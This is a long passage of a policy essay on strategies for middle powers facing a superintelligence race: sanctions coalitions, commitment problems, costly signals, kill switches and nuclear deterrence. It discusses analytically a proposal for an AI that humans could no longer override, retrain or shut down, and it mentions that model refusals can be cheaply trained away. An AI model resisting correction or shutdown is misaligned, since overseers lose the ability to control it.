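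Members could not solve the problem by writing a new right into their agreement, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of countries that have not joined it. The MIRI draft has a slightly stronger legal basis, since the United States and China would agree in advance not to treat limited protective actions as aggression. Yet the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The Security Council could lawfully authorise force without waiting for an armed attack, but the United States and China can each veto that decision.

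Threatening force to deter a state can be illegal even if nobody attacks. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. The economic measures are much easier to defend legally, because general international law does not require countries to trade with one another. World Trade Organization rules restrict embargoes, with exceptions for national security, but governments disagree about how far these exceptions extend.

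### Could the superpowers outlast the sanctions?

The coalition's economic penalties might hurt its own members more than the superpowers. In 2024 the European Union exported goods worth about €530 billion to the United States and €213 billion to China, together about 4% of its output. The United States exported about $410 billion of goods to the European Union and India, or 1.4% of its output. Complete isolation would do more damage than the loss of these exports, because some imports are hard to replace. But a superpower that expected to win permanent dominance could endure a recession. North Korea, a far poorer country, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions.

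Supporters can answer that the coalition doesn't have to ruin a superpower's economy if it can withhold the machines and parts needed to make AI chips. Members that control the supply could do this, at least until the superpowers built their own replacements. The delay would also give governments time to negotiate. If one superpower joined the coalition, the other would face a much larger group. These arguments depend on members staying together while the United States and China offer each of them a better deal.

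### Could the threats start a war?

Economic pressure has led to war before. In July 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil supplies, hoping to restrain Japan's expansion. Japan's leaders decided to seize oil in South-East Asia before their reserves ran out, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor. A superpower cut off from chip machinery might similarly take Taiwan or coerce the Netherlands. The self-defence clause adds another danger, because a government that feared an attack on its data centres might strike first.

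The coalition's defenders can reply that the race already carries a serious risk of war. Rendall and colleagues criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of an American lead, for assuming that the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive attack. Penalties that rise slowly would also give a superpower several chances to stop before anyone considered force.

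Writers disagree about how much force an agreement needs. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that once leaders understand how dangerous a race would be for everyone, fear of the conflict it could cause "may be enforcement enough". A coalition could therefore leave out the self-defence clause and rely on sanctions, which would reduce the risk of war but leave it with no way to stop a superpower willing to bear them.

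### The plan has to start early

The 2025 proposal acknowledges that sanctions may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach. In the earlier table, a penalty of 2.5 was enough to stop the race when racing alone was worth 4. If a government came to value racing alone at 20, it would still get 17.5 after the penalty, compared with 3 for holding back. To deter that government, the coalition would need a penalty of more than 17, and there may be no realistic trade sanction that large.

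Inspections also become harder with time. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not clearly bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. If a finished model could do much of the research needed to build superintelligence, inspectors would have to monitor what every large data centre was using its models for. Scher and colleagues are unsure how difficult that would be.

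An agreement that took as long as Kyoto to come into force might easily be too late. Politicians rarely act quickly against a danger that many voters and officials consider speculative, though there is some public support for a ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The polling was by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. When the institute published its call for a ban in October 2025, opponents in Washington pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a superintelligence plan worth more than $53 billion the month before.

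Even if the coalition formed too late for sanctions alone to work, they could still slow the superpowers' programmes while members prepared a stronger military deterrent. But the coalition would then be relying on force, the part of the plan with the weakest legal basis and the greatest risk of war. To avoid this, middle powers would have to take superintelligence seriously enough to make large sacrifices before either superpower became convinced it was about to win.

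## Binding the leading state before it gains control

Middle powers that cannot prevent superintelligence from being built may still be able to limit what the leading state does with it. They would have to use the influence they have now, because that state may no longer need their help once it has superintelligence.

The superpowers have their own reason to accept limits while nobody knows who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one had won, it would no longer have an incentive to share.

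A middle power has almost no chance of winning the race to superintelligence, so it cannot offer the same promise in return. It has to offer the leading state things that state wants today, or persuade the superpowers to extend their promise to everyone.

### An AI that refuses to subjugate other countries

Tom Davidson's plan for middle powers, published by Forethought, starts with securing access to frontier AI. Its second stage covers what they should do if the United States is heading for total dominance anyway. They would first ask for a pause. Davidson thinks the United States might reject this, and a pause would only delay superintelligence, so they would also demand that the United States build its superintelligence to refuse to crush them.

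At a minimum, the AI would never attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still grow far richer than everyone else, but people elsewhere could be very rich by today's standards and live in freedom. A more ambitious version would train the AI to guarantee other countries equal access to frontier systems.

In Davidson's optimistic case, binding itself would be a small sacrifice for the United States. It would lose the option of seizing control of other countries, which he doesn't think is an important American goal. In return, those countries would cooperate economically, leave American data centres alone and not threaten nuclear war.

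In Davidson's pessimistic case, the promise binds only if people can no longer override the AI. Otherwise American officials could retrain it, switch it off, train a more powerful one, pass new laws or have the armed forces destroy the data centres it runs on. To rule this out, the United States would have to permanently hand military and political power to an AI, and he accepts that Americans might think this insane.

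Other countries would also struggle to check that the handover was real. They would need to know whether people could still defeat the AI with the help of other AIs, and inspecting its training would not be enough to establish this. Davidson compares the problem to predicting who would win a civil war. He expects governments would more likely hand over control gradually, with no clear point after which they could not take it back. A middle power would then never know exactly when the promise became binding.

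Davidson has also suggested a promise that lasts only two years. This might outlast an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Progress would then depend more on chips, so the countries that supply them would regain some leverage. A two-year promise is easier to accept, but a leader with bad intentions could wait for it to expire.

### Why a promise stops holding

Suppose that by breaking a promise, the leading state would lose 50 in trade and reputation and gain 20. The state keeps the promise, because it would be 30 worse off if it didn't. If superintelligence raises the gain to 500, the state comes out 450 ahead by breaking the same promise. This is the commitment problem, and it arises even if the government was sincere when it made the promise.

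In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They hope this would make adversaries less likely to start a war to stop American AI development. Promises are easy to make, so they look at costly signals, which are actions that impose a cost on the government taking them. They distinguish four kinds, according to when the government bears the cost and whether the cost depends on its later behaviour. The table applies the numbers above to a signal that costs 50.

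| Signal | When the leader pays | Result if it keeps the promise | Result if it breaks the promise to gain 20 | Result if it breaks the promise to gain 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public pledge | Only if it breaks the promise | 0 | −30 | 450 |
| Sunk cost, such as money already spent | Now, whatever it does later | −50 | −30 | 450 |
| Instalment cost, such as the upkeep of a foreign base | Later, whatever it does | −50 | −30 | 450 |
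| Reducible cost, such as a refundable deposit | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | 0 | −30 | 450 |

If breaking its promise would gain the leader 20, only tying hands and reducible costs make it keep the promise. Sunk and instalment costs leave it 20 better off if it breaks the promise, because it loses the 50 either way. Patell and Guest argue that these costs also reveal little about the leader's intentions, though they can sometimes do so elsewhere, as when a government mobilises troops to show that it is willing to fight. A government that secretly plans to dominate others has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an early war, so it will accept at least as high a cost to look peaceful.

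In Patell and Guest's model, a promise restrains an aggressive government only if it would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking the promise. With a gain of 500, all four signals fail. They call this the power shift problem. The loss may shrink while the gain grows, because a state that no longer needs other countries has little reason to care about its reputation with them. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to foreigners either, especially if the United States benefited.

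Much therefore depends on whether the gain would be as large as 500. The gain stays small in Davidson's optimistic case, because a country that can already have all the wealth it wants gains little by ruling Canada. But a government might want control for security. It might shut down every other country's AI programme to make sure that nobody ever built a rival superintelligence, and that alone would violate those countries' sovereignty.

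Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A new president may be more aggressive, or the current one may become so as dominance comes within reach. Suppose each American election had a 5% chance of producing a government that would break the promise. The chance of at least one such government over five elections, or 20 years, would be about 23%.

An adversary has to weigh this risk against what it would lose by acting now. In the model, it should hold back only if the chance of betrayal is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from subjugation. If it would lose 20 units from war and 100 from subjugation, it could tolerate a 20% chance of betrayal, but not 23%.

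Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which remove the option of attacking. Davidson's second stage is one example. Another is building AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably, and even a system that refused to design weapons might produce scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

The guarantee would also have to carry over to the next generation of AI, so each system would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked it. But many researchers think people need to be able to change an AI's goals to prevent accidents, and a permanent guarantee would deliberately take that ability away. The more firmly it bound the American government, the harder it would be for anyone to change an AI that turned out to be dangerous.

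Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which adversaries don't know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use that advantage against them. In those cases, several imperfect measures together might be enough to make war look like a bad choice.

### Reassuring allies

Allies face the same commitment problem as adversaries, since neither Japan nor Russia could enforce a promise against a United States with superintelligence. But the United States would reassure an adversary to prevent it from starting a war, while an ally is much more likely to withhold chips or cooperation. An ally that has nothing the United States needs therefore gives it little reason to bind itself.

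Allies that do hold a chokepoint could reasonably ask for stronger guarantees than an adversary could. If withholding chip machinery would do a group of allies only 5 units of harm, and subjugation would again do 100, they should withhold it once the chance of betrayal passed 5%. This assumes that withholding the machinery would stop the leader from gaining a decisive advantage.

Allies also need a broader promise. Patell and Guest are concerned with threats to a country's survival, but the United States could leave an ally intact and still dictate its taxes, trade and foreign policy. An ally would want continued access to AI and protection from that kind of pressure, both of which are harder to define than a ban on attack.

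Some measures that would reassure China could make allies less safe. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. If these responded only to attacks on the United States, they would not protect South Korea. If they also responded to attacks on allies, an aggressive American government could justify using them by claiming to defend an ally.

Allies are better placed than rivals to check what the leader is doing. They share intelligence with Washington, supply US chipmakers and host some US data centres, so Washington could give them access that it would never give Beijing.

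### What an outsider could check

The easiest measure to introduce is a set of published rules for the AI a government uses. Developers already write "model specs", documents that set out how an AI should behave. Davidson wants middle powers to demand to see the specs of powerful AIs used by the American government, and to argue that military AI should obey international law. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter.

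Outsiders can read such a document and test any model sold to the public, but they cannot tell whether the armed forces use a different version. Anyone with a model's parameters can also cheaply train away its refusals. Patell and Guest therefore propose rules for government users as well. Auditors would investigate if someone removed a protection, few people would have access to unprotected models, and officials would change the rules only through a public process. Allies could ask for their own auditors to take part.

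The rules would also have to define what violates sovereignty. Bombing a country clearly does, but a tariff or a cancelled software licence may not. An AI that refused to help with any kind of pressure would prevent ordinary diplomacy, but allowing all economic pressure would let the leading state dominate other countries without military force.

Domestic law is easier to check because anyone can read it. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress require the president to consult it before any first strike. The law would need careful wording to cover AI attacks. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so an AI attack that took an hour and involved no soldiers might fall outside it. Presidents can also delay telling Congress about covert action, and other governments would know even less than Congress.

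Inspectors would have to establish that the AI systems they know about are safe for other countries and that there are no others. To rule out hidden systems, they might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States. Some researchers propose devices in AI chips that could help by enforcing agreed limits, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that developing them could take several years.

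Even a narrower promise could be hard to inspect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a promise not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. This would protect Britain and France, as well as countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, but in the long term inspectors would have to monitor the leader's entire research system. The leader might also invent a threatening technology that nobody had thought to ban, and by then the other countries would be too far behind to object effectively.

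Shared custody is the easiest physical measure to verify. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them over a network. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This is a reducible cost, like the deposit in the table, but the chips could stay abroad indefinitely while Americans kept using them. The host could count the chips in its own buildings, though it would not know what else the United States had at home.

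The deposit would have to be very large, because the United States could lose all its foreign data centres and still have most of the world's AI computing power at home. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the American economy grows. They also warn that a superintelligent state might take the chips back by force. It would have to seize them just as it attacked its victim, before the host could destroy them.

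### A switch in allied hands

Davidson also proposes that allies hold kill switches for data centres in the United States. Allies would keep supplying chips in return for access to frontier AI, and could destroy the data centres if the United States later withdrew that access. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and expects it to become realistic only after governments grasp what superintelligence could do. He mentions a related idea of putting data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

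Unlike lost trade, the threat of losing its data centres might outweigh the leader's gain from breaking the promise. Suppose the leader values its data centres at 1,000 and sees a 60% chance that the switch would work and the allies would use it. Its expected loss from breaking the promise would be 600, more than the gain of 500. If the leader's AI found flaws in the switch and cut that chance to 40%, the expected loss would fall to 400, and the leader would gain by breaking the promise. The leader could also secretly build data centres without switches.

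Allies would have to decide how many of them must agree before anyone could use the switch. If any of five countries could use it alone, and each had a 1% chance per year of a false alarm or a hacked system, the yearly chance of an accident would be almost 5%. If all five had to agree, the leading state could protect itself by bribing or threatening one of them.

Patell and Guest describe an automatic version, in which evidence of an American first strike would trigger the loss of weapons, AI systems or other key assets. They compare it to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint by one participant would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. No country could therefore use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. These three middle powers carried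 out a threat that others could not block, but Iran is much weaker than the United States.

Washington would have good reasons to refuse a switch. China might hack it, or an ally might use it to blackmail the US in an unrelated dispute. Patell and Guest think today's American government is very unlikely to accept even their own speculative measures, which would require it to give up so much sovereignty, and they are not sure it should. Allies would probably have to threaten something almost as serious as halting chip supplies to get a switch.

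### The American offer of 1946

The United States once offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb, which many people considered a decisive weapon. *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed that an international authority take over dangerous nuclear work and that the United States disclose what it knew "by progressive stages". In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented a tougher version to the United Nations.

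Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage all nuclear activities that could threaten world security, and it would inspect and license the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. In return, the United States offered to stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share its knowledge, but only after the controls were working, according to the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

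The order of these steps caused much of the trouble. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) explains that American officials wanted to keep their nuclear advantage during the transition. The United States had quickly reduced its armed forces after the war, while the Soviet Union kept large armies. The officials also left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

The Soviet Union would have had to open its uranium deposits to a survey at the start. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that Moscow had only two cards to play, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies. He complained that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game (quoted in Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

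Moscow replied within five days by proposing to ban nuclear weapons first. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, 10 of the 12 members of the UN commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The 10 included the middle powers Canada, Australia and Brazil, but their support could not overcome the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

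Better diplomacy might not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his negotiator, Andrei Gromyko, later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its existence.

A middle power that supplied chips now in return for limits on superintelligence later would give up its leverage first, as the Soviet Union did. Exchanging concessions in small steps would be safer. For example, the Netherlands could approve each year's exports of chipmaking machines only after the United States had placed another batch of AI chips in allied custody.

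The two cases also differ in important ways. Stalin could refuse the American offer because he could build his own bomb, which he tested in 1949. Few middle powers have such an alternative, so they might have to accept worse terms. The leader may also be less willing to make an offer. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas nobody has identified a similar limit for AI.

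### Institutions that limited American power

The United States accepted some lasting limits on its power after 1945. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* that powerful countries try to build a stable order after major wars, and that the kind of order they get depends on how well they can make commitments and restrain their own power. In NATO, for example, the United States gave weaker countries a voice in joint decisions and made its own behaviour easier to predict, so they had less reason to resist American leadership.

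The best evidence for this view comes from the end of the Cold War. Many theorists expected American alliances to weaken once the Soviet threat was gone. Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, credits their survival partly to institutions that bound the United States and its allies together. The United States became the only superpower in 1991 but did not use its new freedom to subjugate Germany or Japan.

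But it still needed allies for trade and military bases, and Russia still had thousands of nuclear weapons. A state with sole control of superintelligence might face neither limit. It would also have less to gain from institutions. In a review of the book, Talbert (2019) describes Ikenberry's subject as how the winners of major wars tried to restore order and perpetuate their control. Winners have good reason to set up rules that will outlast their power if that power will eventually fade, but a permanent advantage would remove that reason.

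*Review by Alex Roland* (2003) notes that Ikenberry concentrates on modern states that were not predatory. Ikenberry's history therefore gives little guidance about a leader that wants to dominate others. It offers more hope about the United States than about China, because Ikenberry considers democracies better at making credible commitments. Outsiders can watch a democracy make decisions and lobby its politicians, although its voters can also replace a restrained government with an aggressive one.

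The post-war institutions gave the United States more to lose by ignoring its partners, but it could still ignore them. In August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold without consulting those governments, breaking a promise central to the post-war monetary system.

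## Whether superintelligence would give one state decisive power

A promise from the leading state matters most if superintelligence would let that state ignore everyone else. The argument that it would has four steps. First, AI takes over AI research. Second, the leader's advantage grows because its AI keeps building better AI. Third, the leader uses this advantage to develop weapons that nobody else has. Fourth, these weapons stop its nuclear-armed rivals from retaliating. If any step fails, the leader may still become very rich and powerful, but some countries could keep refusing its demands.

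### How much AI research AI does

AI already does a good deal of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had almost no room left to improve. Reproducing a result is easier than discovering one, so the test covers only part of a researcher's job.

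In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research its models lead. The share, as rated by Anthropic's own models, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work. Despite the rise, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

One likely reason is that people have become the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now holds back Anthropic's work. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, the whole job would go only five times as fast. For a 20-fold speedup, people could do no more than 5% of the work.

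Even full automation might not start an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI speeding up its own progress without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power for training. Whether this happens depends on how much improvements in AI speed up research and how quickly new discoveries become harder to make.

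Suppose AI's ability doubles in 12 months, and this doubles the research AI does each month. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next will take nine months and the one after that just under seven. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much research as the last, the next will take 15 months, and progress will slow down even if AI does all the work. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to know which case applies. If the leader needs more and more chips to keep accelerating, it will still depend on the countries that make them.

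### Would the lead grow?

If a follower is six months behind and has similar resources, its own intelligence explosion should start six months after the leader's. The leader would have a huge advantage in the meantime, but only about six months to turn it into lasting power.

Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that no single threshold separates superintelligence from what came before. China would probably remain a great power if its AI always stayed nearly as good as America's, even if the United States reached superintelligence a week earlier. China might keep up by stealing American models, although it has fewer chips to run them on. The leader could respond by using its best AI to disrupt the follower's programme. Open models would help followers too, as long as companies kept releasing them.

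Katzke and Futerman conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would be decisive only if it increased military power extremely rapidly or suddenly. If the increase were gradual, other states could build their own systems or interfere before the leader gained a decisive advantage.

### From better AI to better weapons

Some writers expect superintelligence to produce a "wonder weapon" that overwhelms every existing defence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But in addition to better weapons, the few hundred Spaniards who marched on the Aztec capital had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of the defenders.

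*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more specific case based on cost. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth, because so much of that cost is engineering and paperwork. If an interceptor cost only $100,000, the defender could easily afford to build more.

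Pimpale's own figures suggest that this would be difficult. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. In the accounts he uses from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of materials, manufacturing and launches. Pimpale expects larger savings on military products, because secrecy and regulation add so much to their cost.

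New weapons also take time to build. James Fearon, an American political scientist, writes in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production methods and thousands of decisions about how to use it. People and organisations disagree about those decisions, and better AI cannot eliminate these disagreements. Cyberweapons are an exception because they need no factories, so they are the weapons that a state with a six-month lead would most likely have ready.

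### Could the leader prevent nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear weapons let a weak country hurt a strong one without defeating its army first. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. But its nuclear forces make an invasion too dangerous to attempt, and the United States, despite its huge arsenal, has not persuaded North Korea to give them up. Superintelligence would change this only if the leading state could destroy a rival's nuclear forces, cut them off from their commanders or shoot down whatever they launched.

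| What the leader would have to do | How AI could help | How the rival could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Find every submarine | Combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data, and direct fleets of underwater drones | Jam sensors, play recordings of submarine noise and patrol in guarded home waters |
| Find every mobile launcher | Search satellite images much faster than people can | Put netting over roads, build decoys and drive faster |
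| Shoot down surviving missiles | Tell warheads from decoys and make interceptors cheaper | Add decoys, use missiles that change course or smuggle bombs in |
| Stop the order to retaliate | Break into command networks | Isolate the networks, dig deep bunkers and give submarine captains sealed orders |

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that deterrence would probably survive. Many of the responses are cheap and need no advanced AI. An attacker would also have to succeed against everything at once, without having tested the whole plan. With an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would destroy all of them only 37% of the time.

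Pimpale replies that the attacker can combine methods. If each launcher had one missile and interceptors stopped 90% of the surviving missiles, the chance that none got through would rise to about 90%. He thinks radar satellites could spot moving submarines by their wakes and underwater drones could then follow the submarines. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that drones could cover enough of the ocean, and a single missed submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

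Experts also disagree about how much damage would deter an attacker. Many academics think the prospect of losing even a few cities is enough. American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so an AI that destroyed 90% of a rival's weapons could make American threats more believable. A leader who accepted that reasoning might use force even if a first strike would be far from perfect.

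The case for deterrence depends heavily on rivals having time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that an intelligence explosion could create a dangerous period if AI improved faster than rivals could adapt. Some advances would also be hard to notice. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites, but they might not know that American computers had become much better at analysing images the United States already had.

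Nobody can rule out that superintelligence could defeat deterrence by methods people have not thought of. Fearon replies that if superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow, governments cannot plan for it at all. He admits that an AI able to brainwash a country's leaders would defeat deterrence, but he considers mass mind control fanciful. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat that is hard to imagine can still be likely. They compare people discussing how superintelligence might disarm them to gorillas discussing how humans might defeat them.

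Fearon and Winter-Levy have the better case against the methods anyone can describe today if rivals have a few years to respond. With only a few months, rivals might not finish their countermeasures in time.

### Which countries deterrence would protect

Britain would be easier to disarm than Russia. All its nuclear weapons are on four submarines, and it normally keeps at least one at sea. The attacker in the earlier example, which had only a 37% chance of destroying all 100 launchers, would have a 99% chance of destroying a single submarine. It would also have to hit the submarines in port, but their location is known. The captain at sea carries a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if Britain has been destroyed, so cutting communications would not be enough to rule out retaliation.

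Britain also draws its Trident missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, which makes its deterrent more useful against China than against the United States. France makes its own missiles and can launch some from aircraft, which gives it more independence. Neither country has mobile launchers on land. Both would be harder to disarm if they kept more missile submarines at sea, but each has only four.

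Russia has a large arsenal, mobile launchers and submarines that can stay in protected waters near home. It is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could reach a coastal city while bypassing missile defences. These forces give Russia a good chance of resisting the leader's demands on matters it considers vital. But Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage the leader's AI, because it has little hope of building a competing one.

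Deterrence between nuclear powers would give much less protection to states without nuclear weapons. Fearon expects better AI to help armies take territory from such states, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI would favour defenders once several countries had it, but a country facing a state with sole control would not have that advantage. The same AI could therefore be decisive against Indonesia but not against Russia.

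Japan, South Korea and Germany rely on American nuclear weapons. If China became the leading state, the threat of American retaliation might still protect them, as long as the United States was willing to risk its own cities. If the United States became the leading state, they would have no deterrent against it. Japan's ability to build a nuclear weapon is therefore more valuable if deterrence survives, though building one could provoke an attack before the weapon was ready.

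### Leaders may act on what they believe

A country may start a war over superintelligence even if superintelligence would never have given any state decisive power. Karl Mueller, in the same Perry World House collection as Fearon, argues that deterrence depends more on what leaders expect AI to do than on how fast it actually advances. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence.

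Suppose a government sees a 30% chance that its rival's AI will be decisive, and a 50% chance that the rival would then end its independence. If it values independence at 100, its expected loss from waiting is 15, so an attack that would bring losses of 20 is not worthwhile. Then its spies report an intelligence explosion, and it raises its estimate that the AI will be decisive to 80%. Its expected loss from waiting is now 40. An attack with a 60% chance of stopping the rival would reduce that loss by 24, which is more than the 20 it would lose by attacking, so it attacks, even if the spies are wrong.

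Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival would have to attack before the leader finished building superintelligence, because a rival that could still deter the leader afterwards would have no need to attack. The attacker might use cyberweapons or conventional missiles and hope the war stayed limited. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, a superpower can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do, do not know about the project, or think they can win the race. The project would be hard to keep secret because it would be so large. If rivals think they can win, the superpower cannot count on winning.

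Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why leaders might not attack a rival's AI programme. Many will regard superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. They may doubt that an attack would stop the programme, and both superpowers have nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like but can only guess what losing an AI race would mean. Patell and Guest note that a rival might expect the leading state's advantage to be temporary, which would make waiting less frightening.

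This restraint rests on disbelief, so it may keep the peace for years and then disappear within weeks. Rendall and his co-authors think that visible signs of an intelligence explosion would make leaders much more willing to take risks, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

Preparations for defence also create dangers. A government that fears a first strike may authorise junior officers to launch missiles, or it may decide to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also warns of miscalculation by machines and accidents caused by AI.

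### The American monopoly of 1945–49

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The bomb helped Washington commit to defending Western Europe with far fewer soldiers than the Soviet Union had. It may also have discouraged Soviet forces from shooting at the aircraft supplying West Berlin during the 1948–49 blockade, though Moscow had other reasons to avoid a war.

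The nuclear monopoly did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union. Moscow tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. The United States never attacked the Soviet bomb programme. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a nuclear first strike, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

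Another explanation is that the United States was too weak to win easily. It had only nine atomic bombs in July 1946 and 50 in July 1948. A secret military study in May 1949 concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet armies could also have overrun much of Western Europe in response.

If moral and political limits restrained the United States, they might also restrain a state with superintelligence. But if the United States held back because it had too few bombs, a state with much greater power might not. Later events give some support to the first explanation. Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war in 1954, when the United States had more than ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union could retaliate by then, so the decision does not show what the United States would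 have done without that risk.

The US nuclear monopoly is good evidence that sole possession of a terrifying weapon does not automatically bring control over other countries. But the United States never had a truly decisive strategic advantage, so we can infer little from this case about what a state with one could do.

### How superintelligence differs from the bomb

AI capability is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, because two data centres with identical chips may run very different models. A government can therefore more easily imagine that its rival is about to win, and that belief is harder to disprove.

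The Soviet Union caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons, but a state that falls behind in superintelligence might never catch up, because superintelligence could do its owner's research and perhaps sabotage everyone else's. America's 50 bombs did not speed up American research or slow Soviet scientists.

States with rival AI systems might never reach the fairly stable balance that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually reached. A small improvement in cyberattack capabilities could upset the balance of power from one month to the next, and each side might feel it had to keep racing.

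Finally, a superintelligent AI, unlike a bomb, might have goals of its own and could turn its power against the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman point out that the sudden leap in capability that would make superintelligence decisive would also make it hardest to control. A country can therefore be less sure of being able to use superintelligence the more decisive it would be.

### What each answer means for the five courses

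If AI improves gradually and followers keep up, hedging is the best of the five courses for most middle powers. Siding with a patron also works reasonably well. A ban would require giving up too much for the danger it prevented. A joint frontier system might be worth building if it helped the members' economies, even if it arrived late.

If superintelligence gave the leader power over everyone except states with secure nuclear forces, Russia could safely hedge, and France might be able to. Japan, Indonesia and other states without nuclear weapons would need either a patron or limits on the leader. They would do best to make those limits a condition of siding with it. A joint system would be more attractive if France were a member and agreed to protect the others, though they would have to trust it to risk an attack on Paris to defend them.

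If superintelligence would give one state decisive power over all others, hedging or building a joint system late would offer almost no protection. Siding with the leader would be the Vassal's Wager. The strongest course would be to form a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and the fallback would be to bind the leader in advance.

Governments have to choose a response before they know whether superintelligence would give one state decisive power. Those that think a decisive advantage is unlikely still have a reason to seek inspections and limits, because a superpower that thinks one is likely may start a war. This risk favours the milder forms of prevention and binding, and weakens the case for threatening force, which could cause the war the coalition wanted to avoid.

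## How long control of chips and machinery gives bargaining power

Neither superpower can yet make the best AI chips alone. American companies design most of them, but production depends on the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Control of such chokepoints helps middle powers in almost every scenario that Winter-Levy and his colleagues consider, but its value in a crisis depends on how soon a cut in supply would affect the leading state and what that state could do in the meantime.

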